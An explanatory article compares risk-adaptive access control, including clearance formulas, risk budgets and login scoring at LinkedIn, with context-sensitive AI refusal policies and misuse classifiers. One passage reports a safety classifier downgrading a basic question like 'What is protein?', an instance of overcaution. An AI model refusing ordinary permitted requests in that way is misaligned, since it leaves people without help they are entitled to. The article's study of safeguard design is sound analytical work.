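# What risk-adaptive access control teaches about AI refusals that vary with context

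## Fixed rules and rules that depend on context

Risk-adaptive access control estimates the risk of each request to use a computer system, read a document or move money, instead of applying one fixed rule to everybody. Depending on the risk, the system allows the request, asks for further proof or turns it down. Governments and banks worked on such systems for years before AI companies began to treat refusals in a similar way. An AI model may now answer the same question fully, partly or not at all, depending on who asks it.

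Customers of BMO InvestorLine, a Canadian brokerage, usually sign in with only a password. According to the firm's *A new online security standard*, it asks for a one-time code as well, sent to the customer's phone, only when it needs to confirm who is signing in. This happens, for instance, when the customer uses a new device or is in a different city. Whether the password is enough therefore depends on the circumstances.

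The AI example comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The prompt asks GPT-5.5 for a proof of concept, a small working program that demonstrates a software flaw. The flaw was a published one in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Under the default settings, the model declined to write the attack code and offered safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a security worker whom OpenAI had vetted, it wrote a vulnerable test server, the attack code and the instructions. Defenders can use such a program to check that a repair works, but criminals can use it to attack, and the wording of the prompt doesn't show which of them is asking.

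### Who are you, and what may you do?

Security engineers split the decision into two parts. One is authentication, which establishes who the user is. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, a US government standard (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), describes it as establishing that a person controls the secrets that go with a digital identity. A secret can be something the person knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). A system that requires two of these uses two-factor authentication. According to the standard, authentication gives reasonable assurance that a returning visitor is the same one as last time. It offers little protection against an account holder who deliberately lends out a password.

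Authorisation determines what a person may do. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a decision to grant access, typically made automatically by evaluating the person's attributes. Another NIST definition describes it as verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". Someone who has proved their identity may still lack authorisation. A hospital porter with a valid identity card, for example, may not prescribe morphine.

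Organisations traditionally authorise people by fixed rules. An organisation assigns attributes to each person, such as a role, rank or security clearance, and to each document or account, then specifies which combinations allow access. In the simplest case in NIST's *A Report on the Privilege (Access) Management Workshop* (2010), a reader's clearance must equal or exceed the document's classification. In a banking case, an employee may look into a customer's account if the employee is at least a branch manager, a certified record shows a need to know, and no regulatory issue has locked the account. A military case adds the current alert levels of the armed forces and of their networks.

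So a fixed rule can take in a good deal of context. It is fixed because each condition is a yes-or-no test that somebody wrote beforehand. A person who narrowly fails one test gets the same answer as a stranger. This has advantages, since anyone can work out in advance what the rule will do, and an auditor can check afterwards whether it did so. But *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a paper from the materials of a 2009 workshop that NIST held with the US National Security Agency, objects that under such rules, sharing information with someone who fails the tests always counts as too risky, even when withholding it could do more harm. The paper proposes weighing risk against need each time.

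### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A risk score replaces the row of yes-or-no tests with a number. For logins, this technique is called risk-based authentication, and Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *Pump Up Password Security!* While the user types the password, the service records other information it can observe, such as the network address, the browser and device, and the time of day. Each of these is a signal, meaning information that raises or lowers the score. The service compares the signals with those from the user's earlier logins and computes how suspicious the new attempt looks. A threshold is the score at which the service starts to treat an attempt differently.

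With two thresholds there are three possible outcomes, and *More Than Just Good Passwords? (2020)* gives an example of each:

| Risk | What the service observes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Usual device, place and time | Allows the login |
| Medium | Unknown device, but the usual place and time | Asks for more proof, such as confirming an email address |
| High | Unknown device, an unrealistic location and an odd hour | Can block the login |

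The extra proof in the middle row is a step-up check. It lets the service get better evidence instead of deciding on weak evidence. The check takes a genuine customer half a minute and stops a thief who has only the password.

Any system that sorts requests this way makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when it flags a legitimate request. A false negative is an attack that it lets through. When the system correctly flags a dangerous request, that is a true positive.

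Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In an invented example, thieves make 100 of 100,000 logins. A strict threshold flags 95 of the thieves' logins and 5,000 of the customers', while a lax one flags 60 and 200. Going from strict to lax flags 4,800 fewer customer logins but lets in 35 more by thieves. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores separate thieves from customers perfectly, and they never do. Even at the lax setting, most flagged logins are by customers, because customers make so many more of the logins.

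Wiefling and colleagues explain that if the threshold is too low, the service demands extra proof at every login, and users may as well have ordinary two-factor authentication. If it is too high, the service never asks for extra proof and accepts every attack as a legitimate login. Between these extremes, the tradeoff between security and convenience depends on the quality of the risk score. A crude model that only looked for exact matches in the user's history stopped 96% of attackers who hid behind a VPN (a service that disguises where a user is connecting from), but a tiny change in its threshold reduced that to 53%. A better statistical model lost only a small fraction of its protection. On data from 3.3 million users of an online service run by the telecoms company Telenor, the better model rarely asked for extra proof, even when set to block more than 99% of attacks in which the attacker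 had the victim's password and imitated some of the victim's usual circumstances.

Where to put the threshold is a question about costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is an attack, *M* the cost of missing an attack and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If flagging a request stops the attack, flagging does less expected harm than allowing whenever

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

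If a missed attack is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the service should flag everything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. A step-up check keeps *F*, the harm from a false alarm, small, so a bank can flag activity that is probably legitimate. If a service can only allow or deny a request, each false alarm does more harm.

### Where an AI refusal comes from

An AI refusal is a reply that withholds some or all of what the user asked for. It can arise in two places, and OpenAI's example contains both. The ordinary user who asked for the proof of concept might see a notice that the chat had been "flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", or the model itself might explain what it would not write and what it could do instead.

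The explanation comes from the model's trained behaviour. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and it then does so in its own words, based on what is in the conversation. The notice comes from a misuse classifier, a separate program around the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes the company's classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks its Fable 5 model for a safeguarded biology task, or when the model produces a harmful output. When a classifier fires, the request goes to a less capable fallback model, which can give a malicious user less help. This is a sort of middle outcome, but it isn't a step-up check, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a chance to prove anything.

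Classifier blocks and refusals by the model itself are easy to confuse from outside. A guide for programmers from Anthropic explains that both reach the programmer's software under the label "refusal", and that a further field identifies the classifier responsible for a block. A company can relax a classifier for one group of customers without changing the model, but changing the model's trained behaviour requires training. OpenAI did both. It reduced classifier refusals on GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders, and gave a smaller group GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, last updated in October 2026, warns approved security workers that they may still run into "some model refusals and classifier blocks" on work that the programme allows.

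Classifiers face the same trade-off between the two errors as logins do. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 triggered a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Anthropic defends the general policy by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it accepts that the safeguards will catch legitimate requests. In the inequality above, *M* is so large that even a small *p* justifies a block. That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, but a poor excuse for flagging such a basic question, which should be fixed with a better classifier.

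### Refusals that vary with context

A context-sensitive refusal policy is a set of rules under which an AI system may answer or refuse the same request depending on the user, the setting or the conversation. Every refusal policy distinguishes between different requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models (2026)* pairs prompts that differ in only one of its framework's properties, and an example policy might allow one prompt and refuse the other because of that difference. The decision there depends on what the user asks for, whereas in the case of the React flaw the prompt stays the same and the person changes.

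Context can mean something the user says or something that somebody has checked. A user who writes "I am a penetration tester" supplies stated context, which resembles what NIST calls a claimed identity, a declaration of personal attributes that nobody has validated. A passport or business registration that the provider has examined yields a verified attribute. Providers have good reason to believe a stated bad purpose more readily than a good one, because a good purpose is easy to invent and few people have anything to gain by falsely admitting to a crime. Anthropic, for example, prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, however thoroughly it has vetted the user. It also prohibits other uses regardless of verification, including extortion and election interference, so even a policy that varies with context keeps some fixed rules.

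Describing users and their permissions in the prompt, and training the model to apply them, may not be enough. *Role-Conditioned Refusals (2025)* tested language models on tasks in which the right answer depends on the user's role. The score of one specially trained model fell from 0.77 to 0.55 as the access policies became more complex. Adding a second step to verify the first model's decision gave a score of 0.877, compared with 0.832 for a single step. The paper concludes that access control in language models is a problem for the whole system and not only for the model.

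Trained refusals also shift with context when nobody wants them to. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models (2026)* notes that a refusal can depend on "when, for whom, and under what policy" an action is permissible, and tests requests to send a third party's private information to someone else. Models refused less often when they had to act through a software tool, even though the information was just as private. The size of the drop varied by model. A provider that wants refusals to depend on the user's verified role therefore has to make sure they don't also depend on incidental factors, such as whether the model is using a tool.

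### The central difficulty

A rule that relaxes for requests that look trustworthy gives attackers a reason to look trustworthy. Attackers can also get around fixed rules, by stealing a password or bribing someone with a clearance, but a rule that uses many signals gives them more to imitate, and some signals are easy to fake. FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, the joint guidance US bank regulators issued in August 2021, lists location and network-address matching among the checks that are insecure if used alone.

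Some signals are harder to fake than others. Anyone with a VPN can appear to connect from another country. Wiefling and colleagues studied a signal that is harder to fake, the time a message takes to travel from the server to the user's device and back. To fake that, an attacker needs access to a device that is physically in the right region. Verified attributes are even harder to forge, but Temoshok and colleagues point out that very few technical controls can detect an account holder who willingly shares access, so the person typing may not be the one whose passport the provider checked. Yet a provider that ignored context altogether would have to refuse both the defender and the thief, or help both.

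Three fields of security have long had to live with this problem:

- **Access to secrets.** Risk-adaptive access control, as defined in NIST's *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control*, grants access on a combination of the user's identity, the needs of the mission and the security risk between the user and the system.
- **Logins.** Risk-based authentication compares each login with the user's earlier ones, in order to catch people who have stolen a password.
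- **Payments.** Banks and payment companies use a fraud score, an estimate of how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent, and a customer of BMO, for example, receives a verification code when the bank detects activity that is not typical for that customer.

Login and payment systems mainly have to check whether the user is still the account holder, and they can compare new activity with that person's history. AI providers mostly lack this advantage. With secret documents, someone still has to decide whether to release them even when the person asking is who they claim to be.

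## Weighing the risk of access against the need for it

Under US rules, access to a secret document depends mostly on how the reader's clearance compares with the document's classification, though the reader must also need the document for work. In December 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, concluded that this system "ought to be radically changed", according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004).

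### Why researchers wanted to replace clearance rules

JASON objected that the rules kept information from people who needed it. It wrote that clearing somebody took so long that large numbers of soldiers were "in practical terms, unclearable" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2004). It also wrote that police, firefighters and medical first responders now had a critical need for intelligence about terrorism but had historically seen almost none (in Reason's *Open-Source National Security*).

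The strict rules also failed to protect secrets, because people worked around them. Staff gave documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meetings. In Iraq, the military treated pictures from Predator drones as unclassified and protected them with improvised precautions.

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), by researchers at IBM and the US Department of Defense, explains why workarounds are dangerous. Rule writers can't foresee every case in which the need for access justifies the risk, so organisations grant ad hoc exceptions. These often require slow human approval, and the risk they add is hard to account for. With enough exceptions, the risk has no limit and the policy loses its purpose. An organisation can instead give people near-blanket access in advance, but it still won't know how much risk it is taking.

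J. William Leonard, who ran the government office that oversees classification, broadly agreed with JASON, but he distinguished the battlefield from the bureaucracy in Washington. He added that since the attacks of September 11, agencies had been free in an emergency to share secrets with people who weren't authorised to see them. JASON complained that nobody could adjust this freedom by degrees, and that the system had no "knob that governs the trade-off between security and operational needs".

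The panel proposed that the government first decide how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing each year. These limits have to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk and a limit of zero would stop them all. The government should then share more information until it reaches the limit. Most security policies try to minimise risk, whereas JASON wanted to raise it to the highest tolerable level.

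Weighing risk against need requires a unit of risk. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) describes JASON's "token", which equals the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. The expected damage from an access is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage the leak would do. A paper copy carries more risk than a view on a secure screen, even for the same reader and document, because the copy is easier to lose or pass on. Under a clearance rule, both are equally permissible.

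A weakness of JASON's proposal is that an organisation that deliberately shares up to its risk limit will exceed it whenever its estimates are too low. A more cautious organisation that stays far below the limit can underestimate its risks somewhat and still be safe. Secrecy News criticised the panel for ignoring the political and bureaucratic interests that secrecy serves. The general idea has nevertheless gained acceptance. By 2017, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called eliminating risk entirely "not an acceptable basis" for agencies' classification guides (Federation of American Scientists, 2017), though that guidance covers what to classify rather than who may read it.

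### McGraw's seven steps

Robert McGraw of the National Security Agency worked out how a computer might make a single decision of this kind. His model, *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, imitates commanders in the field, who already share classified information under poor security when an operation depends on it. McGraw notes that the commanders may understand the local consequences but probably don't know the effects on the wider organisation.

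The model weighs two quantities. Security risk is roughly the probability that sharing has unintended consequences, such as the information reaching somebody else. Operational need is the degree to which a mission's success depends on sharing. Older systems also considered need, but only as an extra condition that a person with a clearance had to meet. In McGraw's model, need can open a document that the risk alone would keep closed. The process runs as follows:

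1. The system estimates the security risk of granting the request. It produces separate figures for the people, the equipment and the surroundings, as well as a combined figure.
2. It compares these figures with the levels that the policy accepts for the document.
3. If the risk is acceptable, the system checks whether the policy also demands proof of need. If not, it grants access at once.
4. If any figure is too high, the system checks whether the policy lets need override that kind of risk under present conditions. If not, it denies access.
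5. If the request is still open, the system assesses the need. It may consider the person's organisation, location or rank, or ask somebody else to vouch for them.
6. It compares the need with the policy's requirements, which can differ according to why the risk was too high. It grants access if the person meets all of them and denies it otherwise.
7. It records the decision and the reasons for it, and analyses them to improve later decisions. The owners of the information can use the results to adjust the policy.

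A request goes through step 3 or step 4, never both. Suppose a soldier under fire asks for a map of enemy positions on a poorly secured laptop. The soldier is trustworthy, but the laptop and the location are too risky. If the policy lets need override those two risks for units in combat, the system then checks whether this soldier needs the map. If the soldier asks for the names of informants instead, and the policy allows no override for those, the system denies the request at step 4 without checking the need, however real or urgent it is.

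It is less clear how far an override can go. The paper allows policies under which need outweighs any risk, however severe. McGraw's slides from September 2009, also titled *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, show two thresholds set by policy, and critical need can override risk only between them. The slides' design seems safer to me, because without a maximum, anyone who can fake an emergency can open anything. This is a familiar worry with the emergency overrides that hospitals use for patient records.

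McGraw wanted need to be a matter of degree rather than a yes or no, but he gave no formula for it. *An Attribute Based Framework for Risk-Adaptive Access Control Models*, by Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati, treats need as the purpose of the request. An authority can attest to the purpose, or users can assert it themselves, for example by declaring that a patient needs emergency treatment. The framework attaches a level of assurance to such facts, which reflects how far the system can trust whoever supplied them. This distinguishes a supervisor's word from the user's own, although the framework leaves open how much weight each should get.

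McGraw acknowledged that the system still needed a way to judge people without clearances, and he wondered whether it could run a small background investigation online. Somebody would also have to translate policymakers' intentions into machine-readable rules, and almost every decision would have to be instantaneous. He expected resistance from people horrified at the idea of giving secrets to anyone without a clearance, and he didn't expect a full implementation before 2016.

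### Putting a number on the risk

Cheng and colleagues supplied some of the missing mathematics. They define risk as the expected damage:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

A document's value is the easier part to estimate, because organisations that classify documents already sort them by how much harm a leak would do. Cheng and colleagues treat each level as an order of magnitude, so a document one level higher might be worth ten times as much.

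They distinguish the probability that a reader gives in to temptation and leaks on purpose (*P1*) from the probability that the reader lets something slip (*P2*). The chance that at least one of these happens is *P1* + *P2* − *P1* × *P2*. A traditional clearance rule is an extreme case of the same formula, because it in effect assumes that people with sufficient clearance never leak on purpose (*P1* = 0) and that everyone else always does (*P1* = 1). They point out that people with high clearances are in fact responsible for most leaks of classified information.

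To replace this jump from 0 to 1, Cheng and colleagues calculate a temptation index:

*TI* = *a*^(−(*sl* − *ol*)) / (*m* − *ol*)

Here *sl* is the user's clearance level and *ol* is the sensitivity of the document, called the object. The number *a*, greater than 1, determines how quickly trust and value rise from one level to the next. The number *m* lies above the highest sensitivity the system handles. As a document's sensitivity approaches *m*, the index goes to infinity, because Cheng and colleagues think machines shouldn't make decisions about material that sensitive.

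The index rises with the sensitivity of the document and falls with the clearance of the reader. It never reaches zero, since nobody is completely trustworthy. The same shortfall in clearance also produces a higher index when the document is more sensitive. In the paper's ten-level example, the probability that a reader one level short will leak a document is 13% at level 2, 38% at level 7 and 99.9% at level 10.

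An S-shaped curve turns the index into a probability:

*P1* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (*TI* − *mid*)))

The probability is one half when the index equals *mid*, and *k* determines how steep the curve is around that point. The curve is nearly flat far from *mid*, close to 0 below it and close to 1 above it.

The resulting risk falls into one of three bands. Below the soft boundary, the system allows access. Above the hard boundary, it always denies access. In between, it allows access but takes measures to reduce the risk or hold the user accountable for it. It might audit the user closely, confine the document to a secure machine or limit how fast it releases information.

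As an invented example, let *a* = 10, *m* = 5, *k* = 1 and *mid* = 5. The document has sensitivity 3 and a value of 1,000, and there is no risk of an accidental leak. The soft boundary is 50 and the hard boundary is 600.

| Clearance | Temptation index | Probability of a leak | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 0.011 | About 11 | Allowed |
| 2 | 10 / 2 = 5 | 0.5 | 500 | Allowed at a charge of 450 |
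| 1 | 100 / 2 = 50 | Almost 1 | About 1,000 | Denied |

A traditional clearance rule would also admit the first reader, but it would turn away the other two.

A person's need enters the calculation through the risk of accidental leaks. Each document belongs to one or more categories, such as a particular company's shares, and each user has a degree of membership in each category, from 0 to 1, based on how much they need its information. The more they need it, the more willing the organisation is to accept an accidental leak. If *Pc* is the probability of an accidental leak and *w* is this willingness, also from 0 to 1, then *P2* is *Pc* × (1 − *w*). For a document in several categories, the system uses the highest result.

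Suppose *Pc* is 0.1 for the document above. If the reader with clearance 3 needs it badly and *w* is 0.8, the total risk rises from 11 to about 31, and access remains unrestricted. If the reader hardly needs it and *w* is 0.2, the total risk is about 90, which is above the soft boundary.

### Spending a risk budget

The charge of 450 in the table is the amount by which the risk exceeds the soft boundary. It comes out of the user's risk budget, a limit on the total risk the user may take on over a period, which Cheng and colleagues compare to a credit card limit. A reader with clearance 2 and a budget of 1,000 could open two such documents and would have 100 left, too little for a third. Managers would periodically compare what users achieved with the risk they had spent, reward those who used it well and adjust their limits.

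McGraw's system must determine whether the need is great enough before it grants a risky request. Under a budget, users instead decide for themselves whether a document is worth using part of their budget, and the organisation judges the results later. That avoids a difficult calculation, but it only works on people who expect to stay and care about their next review. A spy who plans to leave with the documents can use the whole budget at once.

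Cheng and colleagues illustrate the model with an imaginary brokerage. A hedge fund manager sometimes needs detailed secrets about one company before making a large bet, but no one can say in advance which company. Under fixed rules, the firm must give the manager nearly all its secrets or none of the useful ones. With a budget, the manager can draw on it for access to a few, and the firm keeps a record. In a market crisis, when ignorance could be ruinous, the security officer can also move the boundaries for all traders and move them back afterwards.

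The paper says that the organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of all the budgets. That doesn't follow if the system deducts only the risk above the soft boundary. In the example above, the reader with clearance 3 could open 100 similar documents without using any budget, creating an expected damage of about 1,100. An attacker could exploit this by spreading a task over many small requests. IBM's prototype prevents this by deducting the whole risk of each access, but routine work then uses up people's budgets too.

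### How good are the numbers?

Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses. They ask only that access which seems riskier get a higher probability, and they suggest that organisations adjust the numbers with experience. They argue that "all access control policies and decisions are guesses", and that their model just makes the guessing explicit. This is right up to a point. A clearance is also a prediction about someone's behaviour, and a rule that treats it as certain is simpler, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

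But a risk budget needs more than a correct ranking, because adding up risk scores makes sense only if a risk of 500 is about ten times as bad as a risk of 50. In the paper's illustration, a reader with the highest clearance has a 4.7% probability of leaking the least sensitive document, or about one leak in every 21 readings, which is clearly not a measured rate.

Small changes in the guesses can also change the decision. If *mid* is 4 instead of 5 in the worked example, the risk for the reader with clearance 2 becomes 731, and the system denies access. If *mid* is 6, the risk is 269 and the charge falls to 219. The other two readers get the same decisions in all three cases. The guess therefore matters most for people near the boundary, the same people for whom the model was supposed to improve on a fixed rule.

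Molloy and colleagues reply that capping the number of tokens limits the damage even when the risk calculations are inaccurate. That is true, but the limit is then different from the one the organisation chose. If leaks are ten times as likely as the system assumes, a budget meant to allow 1,000 units of expected damage actually allows 10,000.

### What the researchers built

IBM implemented the model in System S, an experimental system for analysing large streams of data. Users submitted a question and the maximum risk they would accept. The software then proposed several ways to answer within that limit, some of which could use programs that removed sensitive details. When the user chose one, the system deducted its risk from their risk budget. Cheng and colleagues left three problems for later research: how to divide the budgets among employees, how to estimate accidental leaks, and how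 to handle documents that are harmless separately but reveal a secret when combined. The prototype ran on software that wasn't secure enough for a real deployment.

The NSA built something closer to the knob that JASON had asked for. In *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls*, Gregory and Loscocco describe a document server with a "risk knob" that an administrator turned by hand to choose among policies written beforehand. They didn't try to measure risk. They found it difficult to revoke access that a crisis had justified, since people may have printed or copied the documents before the crisis ended.

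In the NSA prototype, turning the knob made each viewer request every open document from the server again and close those the new policy didn't allow. This worked because the viewer could only display documents, not save them, print them or pass them to another program. Gregory and Loscocco considered the prototype too rudimentary for real use, and thought loosening this restriction would be the biggest hurdle.

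Molloy and colleagues simulated an organisation whose employees could trade risk tokens, in the hope that the tokens would go to those who could do most with them. They compared this market with a traditional clearance system. The clearance system produced greater benefits but significantly more harm, and its results were more erratic. The market gave a better return for the risk.

The simulation used invented distributions because real data about leaks weren't available. It also assumed that the organisation's estimate of each risk lay within one standard deviation of the true value. Critics of risk scores doubt that estimates are this accurate. The result therefore shows what a market could do with fairly good estimates, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can make them. None of these three projects tested its scores against real leaks.

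### Criteria or scores, with or without history

NIST's more recent *Zero Trust Architecture* applies some of the same ideas to ordinary company networks. It covers systems that don't trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. The guidance distinguishes "criteria-based" systems, which apply fixed rules, from "score-based" systems, which add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold. If the score is too low, a score-based system can deny the request or grant less access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

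NIST also distinguishes systems by whether they use history. A "singular" system evaluates each request by itself, which is faster. A "contextual" system also takes into account the user's recent activity. In NIST's example, an employee in a personnel department normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the number suddenly exceeds 100, a contextual system may raise an alarm, since a thief could be using the account. A singular system may not raise one, because the employee is entitled to open each of those records.

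Scores and history can be used separately. The IBM formula scores each access on its own, and the budget adds a simple kind of history, since what a user may do today depends on how much of the budget they have already used. A clearance rule with an alarm for unusual numbers of documents would use history without a score. NIST prefers systems that use history and thinks combining it with scores allows the finest control, but warns that not every organisation has the equipment. It also expects systems to wrongly refuse legitimate requests during an initial period of tuning.

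### The same parts in an AI refusal

Most parts of these systems have a counterpart in a context-sensitive refusal policy:

| Access to documents | AI refusal |
|---|---|
| Clearance level | The user's access tier, a level of permission that a provider gives to a class of users after a set amount of verification |
| Sensitivity and value of a document | How much harm the requested help could do in the wrong hands |
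| Probability of a leak | The probability of misuse, judged from the request, the user's tier and their past behaviour |
| Operational need | The user's purpose, either stated by the user or confirmed by someone else |
| Situational factors | Outside events, such as attacks on a newly discovered software flaw |
| Soft boundary | The risk below which the model simply answers |
| Measures between the boundaries | A step-up check, a fallback model, a partial answer or closer monitoring |
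| Hard boundary | The risk above which the model or a classifier refuses |
| Risk budget | A limit on how much risky help one account can get over a period |
| Records of past decisions | Logs that the provider uses to correct its classifiers and rules |

OpenAI's vetted security worker and the ordinary user asked for equally sensitive help with the React flaw, but the worker had the higher clearance. In the IBM model, a higher clearance lowers the risk, perhaps from above the hard boundary to below it. But Anthropic's ban on helping with extortion applies to vetted users too, so it resembles the limit *m*, which is the same whatever the user's clearance.

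The IBM formula and a misuse classifier estimate the probability from different evidence. The formula uses only labels, so its result doesn't depend on what the reader plans to do with the document. The classifier uses the request itself, which may reveal the purpose but often doesn't show who is asking. A provider that wants an estimate like IBM's therefore has to combine the classifier's output with what it knows about the account.

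McGraw's fourth step would also apply to what users say about themselves. The provider would decide beforehand which refusals a good purpose can lift and what proof of that purpose is required. For any other refusal, the model doesn't need to work out whether the user's story is true.

The NSA's viewer could revoke access by closing a document when the policy changed, because it never let the reader keep a copy. An AI provider can suspend an account or lower its tier, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given. In JASON's terms, each answer is more like a paper copy than a page on a secure screen, so the provider has to weigh its full risk before the model replies.

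## How logins and payments are scored

Websites and banks can test their risk scores more easily than the document-sharing projects could, because they handle millions of logins and payments and later discover some of the thefts.

### The LinkedIn score

Most companies keep secret how they score logins. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016), the first public study of a login score, used data from the professional network LinkedIn. Its score applies only after somebody has typed the right password, so it has to separate the account holder from a person who has stolen or guessed the password. The score uses two features of the login, the IP address, which is a number that identifies the internet connection, and the user agent, which is a line of text that gives the browser's name, version and operating system.

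The derivation takes six steps:

1. The service wants to know how much likelier it is that the login is an attack (*A*) than that it is legitimate (*L*), given the features *x* and the user *u*. It therefore needs the ratio *p*(*A* | *x*, *u*) / *p*(*L* | *x*, *u*), where the vertical bar means "given".
2. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing conditional probabilities, turns this into *p*(*x*, *u* | *A*) / *p*(*x*, *u* | *L*) multiplied by *p*(*A*) / *p*(*L*). The second ratio is the same for every login, so the service can drop it and adjust the threshold instead.
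3. The remaining ratio splits into a part about the features and a part about the user: *p*(*x* | *u*, *A*) / *p*(*x* | *u*, *L*) multiplied by *p*(*u* | *A*) / *p*(*u* | *L*).
4. Hardly any user has suffered enough attacks for the service to estimate *p*(*x* | *u*, *A*). Freeman and colleagues assume that attackers choose their address and browser without regard to the victim, which reduces it to *p*(*x* | *A*). This is reasonable for a criminal working through a list of stolen passwords, but wrong for one who has studied the victim.
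5. They also assume that the features are independent, so the service can treat each one separately and multiply the results. This isn't quite true, since phone browsers turn up more often on mobile networks.
6. Bayes' theorem also turns *p*(*x* | *A*) into *p*(*A* | *x*) × *p*(*x*) / *p*(*A*). This helps because many services already keep reputation scores, which estimate how likely an address is to be abusive. *p*(*A*) is again the same for every login and drops out.

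The result, with one bracket for each feature *k*, is

score = product of [*p*(*A* | *x*ₖ) × *p*(*x*ₖ) / *p*(*x*ₖ | *u*, *L*)] × *p*(*u* | *A*) / *p*(*u* | *L*).

Each bracket compares how common a value is among all users with how common it is for this user, and weights the result by how often the value is associated with attacks. The last factor compares how likely the user is to be a target with how often they log in.

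Suppose a user called Ingrid usually logs in from home with Firefox. Her home address accounts for 80% of her logins, Firefox for 90% and Chrome for 5%. Across the whole site, each address accounts for 0.1% of logins, Firefox for 5% and Chrome for 60%. The attack weight is relative to the average, so an address whose logins are 20 times as likely as average to be attacks has a weight of 20. The last factor is the same whenever someone logs in as Ingrid, and is 1 in this example. The service requires more proof if the score is above 0.05 and blocks the login if it is above 1,000.

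| Login | Address | Browser | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, Firefox | 1 × 0.1% / 80% = 0.00125 | 5% / 90% = 0.056 | 0.00007 | Allow |
| Hotel in her country, Firefox | 1 × 0.1% / 1% = 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.006 | Allow |
| Notorious address in her country, Firefox | 20 × 0.1% / 1% = 2 | 0.056 | 0.11 | Ask for proof |
| Notorious address abroad, Firefox | 20 × 0.1% / 0.01% = 200 | 0.056 | 11 | Ask for proof |
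| Notorious address abroad, Chrome | 200 | 60% / 5% = 12 | 2,400 | Block |

Firefox lowers the score a lot because few other people use it. If Ingrid used Chrome for 90% of her logins, a matching browser would multiply the score by 0.67 instead of 0.056, since most thieves would match it by accident. The second and third logins differ only in the reputation of the address. Without reputation scores, the service couldn't tell Ingrid in a hotel from a thief in the same country who had copied her browser.

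The 1% and 0.01% in the table are for addresses that Ingrid has never used. Her history alone would give them a probability of zero, and the score can't be calculated by dividing by zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for unseen values and use the larger groups an address belongs to, such as its internet provider and country. A new address from the user's normal provider gets a higher probability than one from a new provider, and an address from a new country gets the lowest. Their first version made an address from a new country only about half as probable as a familiar one. Penalising new countries more heavily raised the share of attacks caught from 43% to 88%, at the same rate of false alarms.

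### How well it worked at LinkedIn

Freeman and colleagues took users' histories from logins in the second half of 2014 and tested the score on logins from the first half of 2015. The test data included about 300,000 legitimate logins and two sets of real attacks. One set came from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and LinkedIn's existing defences had stopped nearly all of those attacks. The other set involved accounts that LinkedIn's security team had identified as compromised, so these attackers had got past the defences.

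For comparison, they tried a rule that flags any login from a country new to the user. It flagged 3.7% of legitimate logins, 99% of the botnet's logins and only 6.7% of logins to compromised accounts. The last figure is low partly because LinkedIn's existing country check had already removed the easy cases. When set to flag 10% of legitimate logins, the score caught 89% of all the attacks.

Freeman and colleagues also simulated four attackers who had the password. They then repeated the tests with the same reputation for every address and browser:

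| Attacker | Caught | Caught without reputation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: knows only the password | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| Simulated: also varies addresses and browsers | 99% | 97% |
| Simulated: also uses the victim's country | 99% | 80% |
| Simulated: also copies the victim's browser | 74% | 19% |
| Real botnet | 95% | 99% |
| Real compromised accounts | 77% | 60% |

Reputation scores mattered most against the best-informed attackers. The scores slightly worsened detection of the real botnet, because the botnet used addresses or browsers that LinkedIn didn't consider especially abusive.

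Combining and weighting the features also helped. The IP address and user agent, which every website receives anyway, caught 44% and 47% of attacks separately and 75% together. Weights learned from known attacks raised this to 89%.

However, the 10% rate is high enough that someone who logs in every day could be interrupted about every ten days. Freeman and colleagues call the rate arbitrary but reasonable, and leave each business to choose its own.

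### Tests on a student website

In *What's in Score for Website Users*, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021) recorded 9,555 logins by 780 users of an e-learning site for medical students between 2018 and 2020. They collected 247 features and simulated three kinds of attacker, who all had the victim's password. The naive attacker logged in from anywhere in the world with a popular browser. The VPN attacker appeared to be in the victim's country. The targeted attacker also knew the victim's location and type of browser and device. Most of the students lived in the same city and had similar connections, which made a targeted attacker hard to tell from the victim.

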